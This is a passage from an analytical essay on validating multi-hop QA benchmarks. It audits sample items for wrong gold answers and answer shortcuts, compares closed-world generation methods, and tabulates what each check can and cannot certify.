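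| Graph, knowledge | Who is the sibling of the man born in Canada? | Justin Bieber | Jaxon Bieber fits equally well |
| Graph, knowledge | Which airport is near the parent organization of Robert Hooke's college? | Gatwick Airport | The printed facts include no other airport |
| Text, reasoning | What general type of character is Vellum Quire, the protagonist of a novel? | Fictional character | The question gives the answer away |
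| Text, reasoning | What kind of platform did the retired chancellor start? | A thirteen-word phrase | Sound, but hard to match exactly |
| Graph, reasoning | Who leads the country that circulates Currency_X? | Leader_A | The gold answer is wrong |
| Graph, reasoning | What types of healthcare system does the country that hosted a drug's approval have? | Two types | Sound |
| Table, reasoning | How many other opponents have as many draws as Thorncoil Athletic? | 3 | Sound |
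| Table, reasoning | Which guild has only one record holder? | Nerith Guild | Sound |

The paper abridges the graphs, and probably the text sources too, so the full sources might remove some of these problems or add others. Ten hand-picked items can't give an error rate, but they can show what kinds of fault got past the pipeline.

Neither text knowledge-stress item depends on its K0. The Scrooge item comes from a question about the year Donald Duck was created, and the Kafka item from a question about where Welles shot *The Trial*. A solver can answer both new questions by reading the source, which names Lipiäinen and Kafka, without knowing the year or the place. By the paper's definitions, a solver that fails either item when given this source has made a reasoning error.

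Another possible explanation for the low scores on this split is that Chen and colleagues tested models without the text. According to the instructions for generating text items, a model without the missing fact is likely to fail, "especially in no-context evaluation", and the cards for both items describe a "closed-book knowledge gap". Low scores would be much less surprising under those conditions, because few people could name the director of that music video from memory.

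But the paper never says that the models answered without the source. It defines knowledge-stress by what the source lacks and gives the average length of the text sources as about 1,048 tokens. It also explains one result by noting that a rewritten source might supply the missing fact, which makes sense only if the models could read that source. Even if the models saw only the questions, these two items would test whether they know about Lipiäinen and Kafka, and still wouldn't depend on K0.

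The Hooke item is meant to require two missing facts: that Hooke studied at an Oxford college and that the college belongs to the university. The graph links the university to Gatwick. If the full graph has no other airport, a solver can answer without knowing who Hooke was, just as in the one-county version of the Venn item.

The answer to the Vellum Quire item can be guessed from the question, even though the source and all the names are invented. The question calls Quire the protagonist of a novel, and the protagonist of a novel is almost always a fictional character. A closed-book test would probably have caught this. The gold answer is also debatable, because the source describes Quire as a canal-lantern keeper, which is a type of character too.

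The Currency_X item has the clearest error. In its graph, Country_A formerly used Currency_X and Country_B uses it now. The question asks who leads the country that "circulates" the currency, so the answer should be Leader_B, but the gold answer is Leader_A. The mistake comes from a seed about the Korean yen, whose gold answer is the leader of North Korea because that country formerly used the yen. In the seed, a solver could still settle on North Korea because the graph named no leader for the other candidate, the Empire of Japan. The new graph names a leader for both countries, so a careful solver will answer Leader_B and be marked wrong.

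At least two other seeds are faulty. One is a question about what type of forum a former Soviet statesman started, and its gold answer is a sentence fragment that doesn't describe a forum. The other is a question about which country is the only one with a single pole vault record holder. The gold answer is Germany, but the table also lists just one record holder each for Australia, the Czech Republic and the United States. GPT-5.2 apparently answered "unknown", which is reasonable when four answers are right, but the pipeline treated it as a failure to count.

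The item generated from the pole vault seed is nevertheless sound. It asks which guild has only one distinct record holder, and exactly one guild does. The Thorncoil item is also sound, because Marrowfen, Kestleford and Oakhaven are the only other teams with two draws. Anyone can check both items completely because the tables are short, the names are invented and the source is complete.

### What a closed world allows

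The strongest objection to the whole argument, suggested by the table items, is that a program that generates every fact can also compute whether a question depends on one of them, as the constraint solver does for the Venn items. The program states every rule, so the answer can't depend on unknown background facts. No model can have learned the facts beforehand, and reviewers don't have to guess whether a question depends on them.

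Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a very simple world of this kind. A program puts invented people in a line, describes each neighboring pair, shuffles the sentences and asks about the two people at the ends. With four people, the source could be:

- Amy is in front of Bob.
- Bob is in front of Carl.
- Carl is in front of Dan.

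The question is whether Amy is in front of Dan, and the answer depends on all three sentences. Without the one about Bob and Carl, for instance, the order could be Carl, Dan, Amy, Bob.

Yet a solver can answer from the first sentence alone if it has learned that the questions are always about the two ends of the line. Amy is at one end and in front of somebody, so she must be in front of everybody. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. A program would detect it only if someone had listed the pattern in the questions as background knowledge, so a designer can overlook some background knowledge even in a closed world.

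Wording also affects the scores, even when the logic stays the same. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% when the sentences used "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9% when they described the same lines as running from left to right. With the left-to-right wording, it answered "yes" 78% of the time, though "yes" was correct for only half of the questions. Its score would have been much higher on a test where most of the correct answers were "yes". Jiang and Zhai conclude that a finite set of tests can reveal failures but can't prove that a model has mastered the rule.

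Tao and colleagues apply some of this control to more natural text. Besides inventing names, they add a complete false path for each step. For the Venn item, they might add that Venn was born in Marl and that Marl is in Corrin, so a solver can't answer by picking the only county in the source. On 790 MuSiQue questions, the share of removals that prevented a right answer rose from 27.4% to 94.4% with these changes. With the full source, the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the questions correctly.

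That is a large improvement, but some of it may come from tempting wrong answers left in the text. If someone removes the sentence about Tarrick's county, a model may answer "Corrin" because that is the only county left, even if it could otherwise have found the right answer. The models still answered correctly in about 6% of removals. Language models also wrote and checked much of the added text, so this world isn't fully closed.

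Zhang and colleagues try to keep real facts. In their KGQAGen system, a language model writes a question and a formal query from part of Wikidata, and a program runs the query to confirm the answer. People judged 96% of 300 sampled items accurate, far more than in the older graph benchmarks they reviewed. Running the query checks that Wikidata supports the answer, but not whether a solver could reach it without one of the facts. Solvers may also know facts that are missing from Wikidata.

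Questions set in closed worlds are less realistic. Tao and colleagues note that their planned chains don't cover the full range of things people want to know, and few people need to know the order of 1,024 people in a line. Closed worlds also limit tests of knowledge-stress, because no solver can know an invented fact that the source leaves out. A test of whether a model knows something has to use a real fact, and then there is no guarantee that the question depends on that fact.

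The table lists what each check can certify about an item and what it leaves open.

| Check | What it can certify | What it can't certify |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without the source | If solvers do better than luck, they don't need the source | That the item is sound if they fail, or which fact they need |
| Remove one fact | If a solver still succeeds reliably, it doesn't need that fact | That no other route exists if it fails |
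| Supply the fact | If a solver now succeeds, the fact helped it | That the solver lacked the fact and didn't just need a hint |
| Change the names | If solvers still succeed without the fact, the wording or source probably gives the answer away | That no clue remains in descriptions, dates or missed names |
| Ask a model to review the item | A derivation that others can check | That no other derivation exists |
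| Ask people to review the item | The same, and often that the question is clear | That they noticed every route and added nothing from memory |
| Run a query on a real database | That the database supports the gold answer | That the database is right, or that the question depends on a given fact |
| Keep only items that models fail | That those models didn't get credit | That the gold answer is right or that the models lacked the fact |
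| Use only recent facts | That models trained earlier didn't learn those facts in training | That older facts don't lead to the same answer, or that later models won't know it |
| Run a constraint solver on a complete, invented world | That the question depends on the fact, given the stated rules | That the wording and the generator's habits give nothing away, or that the result carries over to real questions |
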